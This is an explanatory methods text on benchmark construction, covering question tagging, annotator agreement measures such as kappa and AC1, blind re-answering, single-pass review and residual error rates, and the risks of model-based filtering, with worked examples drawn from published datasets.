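The writer knows how the question was meant to work and can tag it immediately, which makes steering possible. But a writer may also have a reason to apply a tag too loosely. HakushoBench accepted only questions that met at least one of its six descriptions, so a writer could get a fairly easy question accepted by tagging it "Visual". A second annotator answered each question without seeing the reference answer, which checked the answer but not the tags.

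In MMOU, the question writers chose the tags, and ten annotators who had not written the questions audited 20% of the items, about 4,000. They checked whether each question was grammatical and relevant to the video, and whether its tags and answer were correct. Goel and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for their annotations without specifying which judgements it covers, and they don't report how many tags were wrong. A sample of 4,000 would have given a precise estimate. If 5% of the sampled items had wrong tags, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.

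This kind of audit also catches wrong tags more easily than missing ones. An auditor who sees "counting" beside a question that involves no counting will probably object, but has to compare the question with all 13 definitions to notice a missing tag. Asking the auditor to tag the question from scratch would reveal both kinds of error, but it would take longer.

A model can tag a finished dataset with little human effort, as ChatGPT did when it assigned topics and answer types to SimpleQA's questions. Wei and colleagues read 300 decisions by their ChatGPT grader and disagreed with only two, but they report no such check of the tags. Sugiura and colleagues did check the tags in HakushoBench, where Gemini 3 Pro sorted the images into 11 types, such as bar chart, map and table. One of the researchers sorted 100 images without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 83. Most of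 the disagreements were about composite images, for which no single type is clearly right.

Agreement between a model and one annotator can hide a weak scheme whose definitions people read differently. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two people and a classifier sorted 120 interventions into types such as "factual correction" and "concept definition". With items that fitted no type excluded, one annotator's kappa with the classifier was 0.46, but the two annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.23.

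### Measuring agreement on tags

Tags are labels, so benchmark builders can measure agreement on them even when they can't measure agreement on question writing. Two people can tag the same questions, and the team can count how often their tags match, even if one person wrote every question.

Separate teams have tagged ARC's questions by topic and by reasoning. Xu and colleagues had two annotators, one of them an expert in standardised exams, each label all 7,787 questions by topic. Boratko and colleagues had ten annotators label 192 questions from ARC's harder part, with at least three labelling each question. These annotators identified the types of knowledge and reasoning each question needs, and the team measured agreement on the label that each annotator put first.

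| Tags on ARC questions | Number of labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, broadest level | 9 | 0.85 |
| Topic, second level | 88 | 0.71 |
| Topic, narrowest level | 406 | 0.58 |
| Type of knowledge | 7 | 0.34 |
| Type of reasoning | 9 | About 0.2 |

Boratko and colleagues report a kappa of −0.683 for reasoning labels, which cannot be right. Kappa would be about −0.18 even if no two annotators had ever agreed, and the paper's counts show that all annotators chose the same first label for 27 of the 192 questions. Calculating kappa from those counts gives about 0.2, and the same calculation reproduces the reported 0.342 for knowledge labels. Two annotators picked at random chose the same first reasoning label about a third of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance.

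The gap in agreement between topic and reasoning tags has several possible causes. Xu and colleagues' annotators had far more practice, and their questions were easier on average. Boratko and colleagues also suspect that annotators often chose the same reasoning tags but put them in a different order. Agreement was low, though, even with a written definition and an example for every tag. Rogers and colleagues point to a similar result in another study, where neither experts nor crowdworkers did well at labelling the types of information a question needs.

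A team can use disagreements between annotators to find what to fix. Xu and colleagues' annotators differed on 44% of the questions. In 18% of these disagreements, each annotator had chosen one label and the question needed both. In another 12%, they had chosen the same branch of the tree at different depths. A clearer rule about second labels would address the larger group. *Toward Dialogue Modeling (2019)*, which tagged questions in conversations, traced many disagreements either to slips, which a second look can catch, or to situations that the guideline did not cover, which need a new rule.

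Discussion also improves the tags themselves. Xu and colleagues' annotators talked through every disagreement, and the team estimates that about 96% of the final labels are correct. This estimate is probably a little high, because the team found errors by inspecting questions where a trained model disagreed with the label, and so would have missed wrong labels that the model reproduced.

If agreement stays low, a team can drop the tag. For *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,576 benchmark questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as working memory. They dropped two of the scales because the models' ratings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.09 or less (1 would mean both models ranked the questions in the same order). The other 16 had correlations between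 0.38 and 0.81.

Prunty and colleagues add that the two models were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for every weaker scale they kept. Most ratings were 1 or 2, though, so two raters could easily be this close without agreeing on which questions are harder. Even if the models agree, they may share a misreading, which only a comparison with people would reveal.

### What the writer intended and what the solver does

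A tag describes a question and may not match how a system answers it, even when everyone agrees on the tag. One ARC question asks how redwood trees change energy from one form to another. A solver who finds the sentence "trees change solar energy into chemical energy" only has to match words, while one who finds separately that plants do this and that trees are plants has to combine two facts. Boratko and colleagues used this example to explain why they told annotators to imagine an ideal source of knowledge and showed them the same search tool.

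Rogers and colleagues point out that a model can also answer a question about pronouns without working out what any pronoun refers to, by using a pattern in its training data, such as a word that tends to go with one answer option. They conclude that the skills a question requires depend on its dataset as well as the question itself.

MMOU's writers and reviewers kept only questions that seemed to require both sound and picture, yet a model given only the picture answered 44% correctly. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that one of the two is not enough, and the best system with both reached 64.2%. But each question has ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. The model must have worked out many answers without the sound, or at least ruled out several wrong options.

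Builders can define the multi-step tag by something fixed, such as the linked sources in the four-tag scheme. They can then report a score on "questions tagged multi-step" without claiming to have measured multi-step reasoning.

### Scores by tag and their margins

A score for one tag rests on fewer questions than the total, so it is less certain. For a score p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

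margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 40 questions and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 40), or about 15 points either way. The system's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

| Questions with the tag | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The gap between two tags' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both are uncertain. With 40 questions per tag, the gap has a margin of about 22 points. The risk of a misleading score also grows with the number of tags. If a benchmark reports 13 separate scores, as MMOU's skills would allow, and their errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one true level lies outside its margin.

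Some published tables report scores for tags with far fewer than 40 questions. Boratko and colleagues scored six systems by reasoning tag, but only one question had "analogy" as its main tag. One system scored 100% on analogy and the other five scored 0%. HakushoBench has at least 100 questions for every tag, which keeps its margins of error to about 10 points or less.

Wrong tags also distort the scores, and adding questions doesn't correct the error. Suppose a system answers 80% of single-step questions and 40% of multi-step ones, and a fifth of the questions under each tag belong under the other. The single-step score becomes 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, or 72%, and the multi-step score becomes 48%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, which understates the system's weakness on multi-step questions.

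Nested tags help with small samples because a team can report scores at whichever level has enough questions. In ARC, for example, about 0.1% of the questions, or roughly eight, are about seed dispersal, so a score on them would have a margin of error of about 35 points. Life science as a whole has about 2,700 questions and a margin of error of 2 points.

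## When can agreement between annotators not be measured, and what can replace it?

Teams can measure agreement on tags but usually not on questions, because each question has a single writer. Often they can instead measure agreement on other work that two people can do independently, such as answering a question or judging whether it is sound.

### How kappa works

Two annotators who guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

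kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. Chance agreement is the share that would be expected to match if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose one annotator tags 70% of the questions as politics and 30% as history, and the other tags 60% as politics and 40% as history. By chance they would match on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. If they actually match on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.57.

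Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more and pools all their labels into one distribution.

The formula needs annotators who judge the same items, work independently and choose from a fixed list of labels. If a reviewer sees a colleague's verdict first and goes along with it, observed agreement rises without a second independent check. Without a fixed list, there are no label frequencies from which to calculate chance agreement. Other coefficients relax some of these conditions, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends choosing one that suits the data. Krippendorff's alpha, for instance, allows missing labels and numerical ratings, but it still needs items that at least two people have judged.

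### When nearly every verdict is the same

Reviewers of benchmark questions usually accept most of what they see, which can make kappa low even when they rarely disagree. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 questions. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. Observed agreement is 92%. Each reviewer accepts 94 questions and rejects 6, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

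Gwet's AC1, which many researchers use for skewed data, has the same form but a different chance term. For two labels, *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives this term as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "accept" verdicts. Here the term is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 11.3%, so AC1 is (0.920 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

Kappa and AC1 differ here only because they calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa sets it at 88.7%, which leaves 11.3 points above chance, and the reviewers achieved 3.3 of them. AC1 sets it at 11.3%, which leaves 88.7 points. AC1's chance term can never exceed 50%, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, so a large majority of one label cannot push it towards 100%.

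The table compares these reviewers with two other pairs. One also agrees on 92 questions but accepts only half of them. The other rejects 6% of the questions at random.

| | Half accepted | Most accepted | Random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 46 | 90 | 88.4 |
| Both reject | 46 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Split | 8 | 8 | 11.3 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0 |
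| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

AC1's weakness is that it can be positive even when annotators judge independently, as Menzner and Leidner point out. In the last column, two reviewers who read nothing score 0.87, and the real reviewers score only slightly higher, at 0.91. Kappa's low value seems more useful here, because a reviewer's job is to find the few bad questions, and the real reviewers each rejected six but had only two of those in common.

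But kappa is also unstable when there are so few rejections. If one reviewer changed a single verdict to reject a question the other had already rejected, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42, while AC1 would move only from 0.91 to 0.92. Menzner and Leidner advise teams to choose their main coefficient in advance and to report the observed agreement, the share of each label and at least one other coefficient. Publishing the counts of joint acceptances, joint rejections and disagreements would be simpler still, since readers could then calculate any coefficient.

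Verbal labels make the confusion worse. On a widely used scale for kappa, 0.29 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect", so the same two reviewers could get either label. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1.

It is common for one annotator to give every item the same label, and kappa is then always zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track harms from AI, had two annotators check samples of its pipeline's output, and kappa was zero in the subsets where this happened. If one annotator accepts everything, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of items that the other annotator accepts.

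*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, one on which raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and another on which they agreed on all 14. The first value is correct if one rater gave every model the same score. The second cannot be right, because with perfect agreement kappa is 1, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if every model got the same score.

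### How a biomedical benchmark used AC1

CondMedQA is a set of 100 medical questions whose answers depend on the patient's condition. For example, doctors usually treat Lyme disease with doxycycline but give pregnant patients amoxicillin. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the questions and the research team checked them. Three annotators with medical expertise then independently judged 30 of the questions.

Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026) chose AC1 for *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* because they consider kappa unreliable when nearly all verdicts are the same. They used AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, for the quality ratings.

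| Judgement | Options | All three agreed | Average pair agreed | Reported coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the condition? | Yes, no | 96.7% | 97.8% | AC1 0.96 |
| Is the answer right? | Correct, incorrect, uncertain | 66.7% | 77.8% | AC1 0.67 |
| How good is the question? | 1 to 5 | 56.7% | 71.1% | AC2 0.60 |

The first row supports their choice. The annotators were unanimous on 29 of the 30 questions, but if the one dissenting vote was the only "no" among 90 verdicts, Fleiss' kappa would be −0.01, which would suggest they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

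The AC1 value in the second row is harder to reconcile with the formula. The percentages imply that the annotators split two to one on ten questions. If "correct" was the majority verdict on every question, AC1 would be about 0.75, not 0.67. Both reported AC1 values match an older coefficient called S, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, so the team may have calculated S instead.

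The raw disagreement rate matters more to users of the benchmark than the agreement coefficient. On a third of the sampled questions, one of the three medical annotators disagreed with the other two about whether the answer was right.

### When agreement is undefined or out of reach

Agreement is undefined when each question has only one writer, so Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ruled out kappa for ListQA's 44 annotators. They instead report review outcomes, which they call a functionally equivalent signal, though whether it is equivalent depends on how many flaws the reviewers notice.

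Their reason applies to writing the questions but not to reviewing them. Reviewers corrected about half of the submitted questions, and two more reviewers checked 20% of the corrections, or roughly 1,000 questions. If those two worked independently, the team could have calculated how often they agreed.

Two people answering the same question in free text will rarely use the same words, so a count of identical answers is a poor measure of agreement. Fernandez and colleagues therefore considered the usual agreement measures unsuitable for SyllabusQA, whose annotators wrote questions and answers in their own words. They asked an experienced college instructor to answer about 20% of the test questions, then used GPT-4 to compare the facts in the instructor's answers with those in the annotators' answers. Precision was 0.707 and recall was 0.664. Similarity of wording was much lower, at 0.419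 on ROUGE-L.

Fernandez and colleagues call the overlap in facts high, although about three in ten facts had no match in the other answer. Some of these may be extra details instead of errors, as when one person gives only the date of an exam and another gives the date and the room. The instructor also had to choose one of the seven question types before answering. Ordinary kappa would work for that choice because it is a label from a fixed list.

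Agreement between annotators cannot be measured when only one qualified person is available. Klie and colleagues could employ only one expert for their survey of dataset papers, because the labels were complicated and the work needed experience in the field. The same can happen with questions in a rare language or a narrow medical specialty.

The most common obstacle to measuring agreement is money. Klie and colleagues recommend that at least two people annotate every item, but note that paying for second judgements leaves less money for annotating more items. A budget for 1,000 judgements pays for 1,000 questions judged once or 500 judged twice.

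Annotating every question several times takes many hours in a large dataset. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 80 seconds per annotation. At that rate, annotating its 307,373 training questions once takes about 6,800 hours, and annotating them five times would take about 34,000. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues collected five annotations per question only for the 15,672 development and test questions.

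### What happens when 25 people answer the same question

Natural Questions uses queries people typed into Google, so its annotators only had to answer them. Any number of people can answer the same query, which makes disagreement easy to study. Each annotator saw a question and a Wikipedia page, then marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name. They could also mark that the page had no answer.

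Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations for each of 302 examples. The most popular long answer to a question accounted for 83% of the long answers, but the most popular short answer accounted for only 64% of the short answers. The three most popular short answers together accounted for 90%.

The extreme case was the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Six annotators marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Six others wanted something more precise, such as a phrase about the pulmonary arteries, and five thought the page had no adequate short answer. The annotators gave 11 different short answers, all of them correct.

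Four of the researchers, who had also written the guidelines, judged samples of the annotations, first separately and then together.

| Verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

Annotators often chose different short answers, but 84% of these answers were acceptable, so treating every mismatch as an error would badly understate the quality of the data. Disagreement about whether the page contained an answer was more informative. When at least 40% of the annotators found a long answer, the researchers accepted 114 of the 122 answers they sampled.

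The benchmark's scoring allows for this variety. If at least two of a question's five annotators found an answer, a system gets credit for giving any of their answers. Otherwise, the system gets credit only for saying that there is no answer. One person's answers are a fairly noisy standard, since a single annotator's long answers reached 80.4% precision and 67.6% recall under this rule, while the most common choice among 20 annotators reached 90.0% and 84.6%.

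A written question usually comes with only one answer, its writer's own. The writer can reduce variation in answers by asking "which organs" instead of "where", but without a second answer the team can't tell how much variation remains.

### Blind re-answering

For written questions, blind re-answering can supply the missing second answer.

*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on 100 multiple-choice questions about 71 videos. Five authors wrote the questions, with one writer per question. Two reviewers who had not written the question then answered it without seeing the key. With the writer's key counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa was 0.826.

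Each question has 26 options, so chance agreement is about 4% if people use the options evenly, and kappa is close to raw agreement. About 83% of the pairs of answers must have matched.

The review flagged 22 questions, mostly because a reviewer chose a different option or found the wording ambiguous. The team then corrected seven answer keys, replaced one question and reworded 23 others without changing their answers. At least nine of these 31 questions had not been flagged. The team also checked early responses from AI models for problems that people had missed, which may explain some of the additional changes.

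Including the writer's answer key changes what kappa measures. The writer chose the answer while designing the question, possibly after many viewings, and knew what the question was supposed to ask, whereas the reviewers had to work that out from the wording. A three-way kappa therefore mixes the two reviewers' agreement with each other and their agreement with someone who knew the intended answer.

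Reporting agreement separately for each pair of answers would be more useful. If the two reviewers agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If all three answers differ, the question is probably unclear or very hard. Agreement between the reviewers also shows whether people can answer the question without the writer's knowledge.

The kappa of 0.826 was measured on the draft benchmark, which had wrong answer keys for seven of 100 questions despite that level of agreement. Correcting those keys presumably raised agreement in the released version. The method also checks only the answers, and two reviewers can easily agree on the answer to a trivial or duplicate question.

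### Judging a sample more than once

A team that can't collect a second judgement for every item can collect one for a random sample. Agreement on the sample measures how reproducible the judgements are, and the result applies to the rest of the set if the same kind of people judged it under the same rules.

Parekh and colleagues used only 30 questions. All three annotators agreed on the accuracy of the answer for 20 of them (67%), with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. With 100 questions and 92% agreement, the margin would be about 5 points.

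Measured agreement also depends on who marks the answers. For *The TechQA Dataset* (2019), a set of technical support questions, two of the researchers independently marked answers to 100 answerable questions. They chose exactly the same passage for 61% of the questions, and their overlap score (F1) was 76.3%. These figures may overstate how well hired annotators agree, because researchers who design a task usually know its rules better.

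TechQA also gave each question that had passed the earlier filters to two hired annotators, neither of whom knew that someone else had the same question. This is worth copying because an annotator who knows about the second judgement may work more carefully on the shared questions than on the rest, or may relax and expect the other person to catch mistakes.

Teams can choose which step a second annotator repeats. Answering the question again tests the question and its answer key, judging it "sound" or "flawed" again tests the review, and tagging it again tests the tag definitions. High agreement on one step doesn't guarantee high agreement on the others. For example, the CondMedQA annotators almost always agreed that a question depended on the patient's condition but agreed much less often that its answer was right.

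### One person judging twice

A person who works alone can judge the same items again after a delay. This is a test–retest check, and it measures stability.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Morris Lee, 2026) describes 400 tasks for AI systems that answer questions from company databases. Each task is labeled by whether the system should answer, ask for clarification, say that the data cannot answer the question, or refuse. Lee was the only reviewer, and later re-judged 50 tasks without seeing the first labels. The two rounds matched on 46 tasks (92%), with a kappa of 0.887.

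That is the same observed agreement as in the worked case above, where kappa was 0.29. Lee's labels were spread over several categories, so chance agreement was lower. The kappa of 0.887 implies that it was about 29%, compared with 88.7% for the two reviewers who accepted nearly everything.

Lee notes that the figure indicates at most how unstable the labelling is, and does not show whether a second annotator would agree. Someone who misunderstands what counts as an ambiguous business question will probably misunderstand it again a month later. The person may also remember the first verdict, which would inflate the match.

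All four mismatches were among the 15 ambiguous tasks, and all came from one family of tasks built on the same template, so Lee considers the effective sample to be well below 50. The two rounds matched on all 35 other tasks. Agreement was therefore 92% overall but only 73% on the ambiguous tasks, which require the hardest kind of judgement.

Following up the mismatches revealed a more serious problem in Lee's own system. Its synonym list contained five phrases that matched 16 test tasks but appeared nowhere in the development questions, so they could only have come from the test set. Lee removed them before running the test and disclosed the problem.

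### Agreement without accuracy

Reviewers who agree may share a mistake, for example because they opened the same faulty web page. James notes that high agreement can also come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that experts with similar backgrounds may share biases.

Suppose 10 of 100 questions are flawed, and two reviewers with the same training miss the flaws in the same eight. Both reject the other two flawed questions and accept the remaining 98. Observed agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but the benchmark still contains eight flawed questions.

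The two reviewers whose kappa was 0.29 rejected ten questions between them. If those are the ten flawed questions, and the team drops every question that either reviewer rejected, the benchmark will contain no flawed questions and be cleaner than the one from the pair with the higher kappa.

The eight questions they disagreed on may also have been sound, in which case the team has discarded good questions. The agreement figures would be the same either way, so someone has to open the sources and check the eight disputed questions, along with a sample of those that both reviewers accepted.

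## What does a single review pass catch and miss?

Many teams can pay for only one review of each question. In single-pass review, one reviewer accepts, corrects or discards each question. How much this improves a benchmark depends on how many flaws the reviewer notices and what the reviewer does with the question.

### Four forms of review

| Form | What the reviewer does | Usually catches | Usually misses |
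|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with the answer in view | Reads the question and its reference answer | Typos, vague wording, wrong format | Second readings, wrong answers that look plausible |
| Blind re-answering | Answers the question without seeing the reference answer | Wrong answers, ambiguous wording | Mistakes that the writer shares, trivial or repeated questions |
| Source check | Opens the linked source and looks for the answer | Copying errors, unsupported answers | Errors in the source, second readings |
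| Sample review | Checks only some of the items | Widespread problems | Flaws in all the other items |

Suppose a writer submits "In which season of Grey's Anatomy did Meredith and Derek get married?" with season 5 as the reference answer, unaware that the couple also had a legal wedding in season 7. A reviewer who reads the question with its answer will probably accept it, since the wording is clear and the answer plausible. A reviewer who opens the linked page and finds the season 5 wedding will probably accept it too. A reviewer who answers the question without seeing the reference answer may come across the season 7 wedding and notice the mismatch, but may also find the season 5 wedding first and stop looking.

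A reviewer who finds every flaw in 100 of 1,000 questions leaves the other 900 unchanged, so reviewing a sample is more useful for estimating how common a problem is than for removing it. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) uses both sampled and full review for its automatically generated benchmarks. Two reviewers judge the same 50 items from each benchmark on whether the supplied text, image or audio matters and whether the question tests the intended skill. Reviewers check the reference answers of all the items, with help from a language model, because a wrong answer spoils an item even if the rest of it is good.

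### The pull of a visible answer

A reviewer who sees a proposed answer, such as "season 5", beside the question only has to find a page that agrees with it, rather than search for any possible answer as a blind reviewer would. Reviewers who are confirming an answer tend to stop at the first match. Accepting an item is also less work than rejecting it, since an objection needs a reason and may start an argument with the writer.

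Some teams hide the reference answer to avoid this. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 327 multiple-choice questions, each with a text, an image and an audio clip. Annotators were supposed to write questions that nobody could answer from only two of the three. After several other checks, a fourth annotator answered each question without seeing the reference answer, and the team revised or discarded the item if the two answers differed. However, this annotator had already seen the question, having gone through it with two colleagues to note which options remained possible when they left out the text, image or audio.

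Seeing the answer can also help a reviewer show that a question is too easy. *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 162 web-search questions meant to require evidence from an image, a video or another non-text source. A second annotator derived each answer again from the cited sources, then split the question into smaller ones and searched for text that answered them. The annotator then searched again with the known answer included, using up to 20 searches. For a question about who directed a film, the annotator searched for the question and the director's name together. A question passed only if it had at least one part that neither search could answer from text. Including the director's name makes it easier to find a page that mentions it, so the second search can reveal text answers that the first one missed.

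Blind re-answering can also flag sound questions, because reviewers make mistakes. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) asked five people who were not public health specialists to answer 600 multiple-choice questions about UK health guidance. They could use a search engine and were encouraged to spend no more than two minutes per question. Their answers matched the reference 88% of the time, leaving 12% as mismatches. Only about 5.5% of the questions were invalid, so a review that flagged every mismatch would have flagged more sound questions than flawed ones.

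### How many flawed questions remain

A reviewer's catch rate is the probability of flagging a flawed question, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging a sound one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submitted questions are flawed, the catch rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the team discards every flagged question. The reviewer flags 120 of the flawed questions and misses 80. The reviewer also flags 40 of the 800 sound questions, which leaves 760. Of the 840 questions in the finished set, 80, or 9.5%, are flawed.

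Let r be the share of flawed items before the review, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate. Then

residual error rate = r × (1 − c) / (r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (1 − a))

The error rate after review is the number of flawed items that remain divided by the total number of items that remain. Review lowers this rate only if the share of flawed items it removes (c) is larger than the share of sound items it removes (a). If a reviewer flags 30% of both the flawed and the sound items in a set of 1,000 questions, the review removes 300 questions and leaves the error rate at 20%.

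The table adds a second and third reviewer with the same rates. Each works independently and sees only the questions that passed the earlier reviews.

| | Flawed questions left | Sound questions left | Residual error rate | Share of this pass's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 200 | 800 | 20% | |
| After one pass | 80 | 760 | 9.5% | 75% |
| After two passes | 32 | 722 | 4.2% | 56% |
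| After three passes | 13 | 686 | 1.8% | 35% |

Later passes remove fewer flawed questions but almost as many sound ones. In the third pass, about two of every three discarded questions are sound. Losing them matters a lot if each question took an expert an afternoon to write, but hardly at all if a model can write replacements in seconds.

A team can also repair flagged questions instead of discarding them. If every repair works, one pass leaves 80 flawed questions in 1,000, or 8%. If a quarter of the repairs fail, it leaves 110, or 11%, which is a higher share than discarding would leave.

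A repaired question also needs a new check, because the review covered the earlier version. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for AI systems, has feedback from human experts for 394 of its 406 tasks. But its builders later adapted tasks and grading criteria without another human review, so some of that feedback may be about earlier versions.

The 60% and 5% rates are assumptions, and few projects know their own. A team can measure its catch rate by adding questions with known flaws to the review queue and counting how many the reviewer flags.

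### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The figure of 4.2% after two passes is correct only if the second reviewer is as likely to notice the remaining flaws as the first reviewer was to notice the original ones. The second reviewer is usually less likely to notice them, because the flaws that remain are hard to see.

Suppose half of the 200 flaws are easy to spot, such as a missing unit, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are hard to spot, such as an unknown second wedding, and each reviewer catches 30%. The average catch rate is still 60%, but 10 easy flaws and 70 hard ones remain after one pass. The second reviewer therefore catches only 30 of those 80, and 6.5% of the questions remaining after both passes are flawed.

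In the extreme case, both reviewers notice exactly the same flaws. The second catches nothing new but still discards 38 sound questions, so the error rate rises slightly.

| Number of passes | Independent reviewers | Easy and hard flaws | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% |

A second pass is more useful if the reviewer has different knowledge or uses a different method. After a source check, for example, blind re-answering would probably find more new flaws than another source check. Reviewers who did not write the questions also help. For *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about images, two independent checkers from outside the annotation team reviewed each of 2,138 groups of three questions.

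*MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how two reviewers can miss the same errors. It turned 128 questions about charts and tables into 8,960 items covering 24 languages. Two annotators each inspected a share of the items, then cross-checked each other's items if the automatic screening had flagged them or the first annotator had found a problem. The screening flagged 7,329 items (82%), so at most 1,631 were inspected by only one annotator.

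Two annotators, both native Chinese speakers who also knew English, reviewed all 8,960 items. For the other 22 languages, they relied on Google Translate and Gemini, and Google Translate had also produced the initial translations. The review caught some errors, such as an Indonesian label that translated the "reef" in "reef knot" as a coral reef. But if Google Translate renders a wrong word back into the right English one, both annotators will probably accept it. The paper acknowledges that uncertainty remains for languages they did not know. The annotators accepted every item, some after repairs, but the team did not count the corrections, so there is no way to tell how many of the flags were justified.

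Reviewers can also share a blind spot because models solve questions differently from people. TRIAD's reviewers confirmed that at least two options remained possible when they took away the text, the image or the audio. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85.7% of the questions correctly with only the text, compared with 90.4% with all three. People with only the text answered 41.8% correctly. Kang and colleagues attribute such scores to shortcuts and prior expectations, since the text does not rule out the other options. They may be right, but an option can be possible and still be much less likely than another. The reviewers checked only whether options were possible, so their review could not reveal that a model can do well without the audio.

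### Preparing reviewers to work alone

Harris and colleagues used a language model to write the 8,090 questions in PubHealthBench from UK government health guidance, then had people review a random sample of 800. Pairs of reviewers judged the first 150, and the whole group resolved every disagreement by discussion. The same reviewers then judged the other 650 individually. The team estimates that 5.5% of the full benchmark is ambiguous or invalid (95% interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

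The joint round was necessary because judging whether a question is valid is subjective. In an earlier trial on 150 questions, two experts agreed on only 81%, with a kappa of 0.39. One expert may think a question about vaccination has to state the patient's age, while another thinks the context makes it obvious. Most of the invalid questions had a "wrong" option that was as good as the reference answer, and the quality of an option is also a matter of degree. If each person had worked alone from the start, the verdict would have depended more on who reviewed the question.

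Double review of a small first batch is a way to get consistent single reviews that takes little extra work, since it added only 150 judgements to the 800 the sample already needed. But discussion also makes reviewers judge more alike, so if they agree to tolerate a certain kind of flaw, they will all tolerate it in later single reviews.

### Automatic first checks

Programs can check every item before a person sees it, and they reliably catch flaws with a fixed form, such as a missing unit, a broken link or a number that changed in translation. MInfoVisQA's programs checked that the numbers were unchanged after translation, but they could not check whether the translated sentence still meant the same thing.

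Language models can also look for missing context, unclear wording or a second correct option. Harris and colleagues tested this on questions from an early version of their pipeline. They accepted many false alarms to get a high catch rate, because they could generate as many new questions as they needed. The checking model, Llama 3, flagged 44% of the test questions. Discarding these would have cut the share of invalid questions from about 16% to about 8%.

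These figures are enough to estimate the model's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Of 1,000 questions, 160 would be invalid and the model would flag 440. About 45 of the 560 remaining questions would be invalid, so the model would have caught 115 of the 160, or about 70%. The other 325 flagged questions would be sound, a false-alarm rate of about 40%. These estimates are rough because the test set was small. A filter like this would badly damage a set of questions written by experts, since it would discard about four in ten of the good ones.

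The rates also change with the questions. After Harris and colleagues improved the prompt and switched to a better model for writing questions, the same kind of check flagged only 8% of 15,666 questions. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 40% would have flagged far more. A catch rate measured on an early batch may therefore be a poor estimate for a later one.

A more serious risk is that the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions or the models being tested. In PubHealthBench, Llama 3 checked questions written by Llama 3.3, a closely related model that was also one of the 24 tested. In MInfoVisQA, the same model could generate and review an item, which the paper does not count as independent validation. If the writing and checking models both give two doses for a vaccine when the guidance specifies three, the checker will pass a question with the wrong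 answer, and tested models that make the same mistake will get a point for it.

Using a model to solve the questions causes a different problem, because filtering by its answers can inflate that model's score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer. The checking model answers 720 of the 900 sound questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 10 of the flawed ones. If the team discards every question on which the model and the reference answer differ, 730 remain and only 10 (1.4%) are flawed. But the checking model would score 100% on this benchmark, because the team has also discarded the 180 sound questions that the model got wrong. Related models would probably score too high for the same reason.

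The 270 mismatches are better used to decide what experts should look at. A third of them are flawed, compared with a tenth of the original questions, so an expert who starts there will find errors more than three times as fast. Zhai and colleagues took this approach in their audit of Humanity's Last Exam. When several strong models all failed a question, experts might check it again for hidden assumptions or a wrong answer key, and they made the final decision. Kang and colleagues released a checker that by default uses GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate whether an item meets TRIAD's rules, but the annotators chose the benchmark's questions themselves. Both models are among the 14 tested, so letting the checker select the questions could have biased the comparison.

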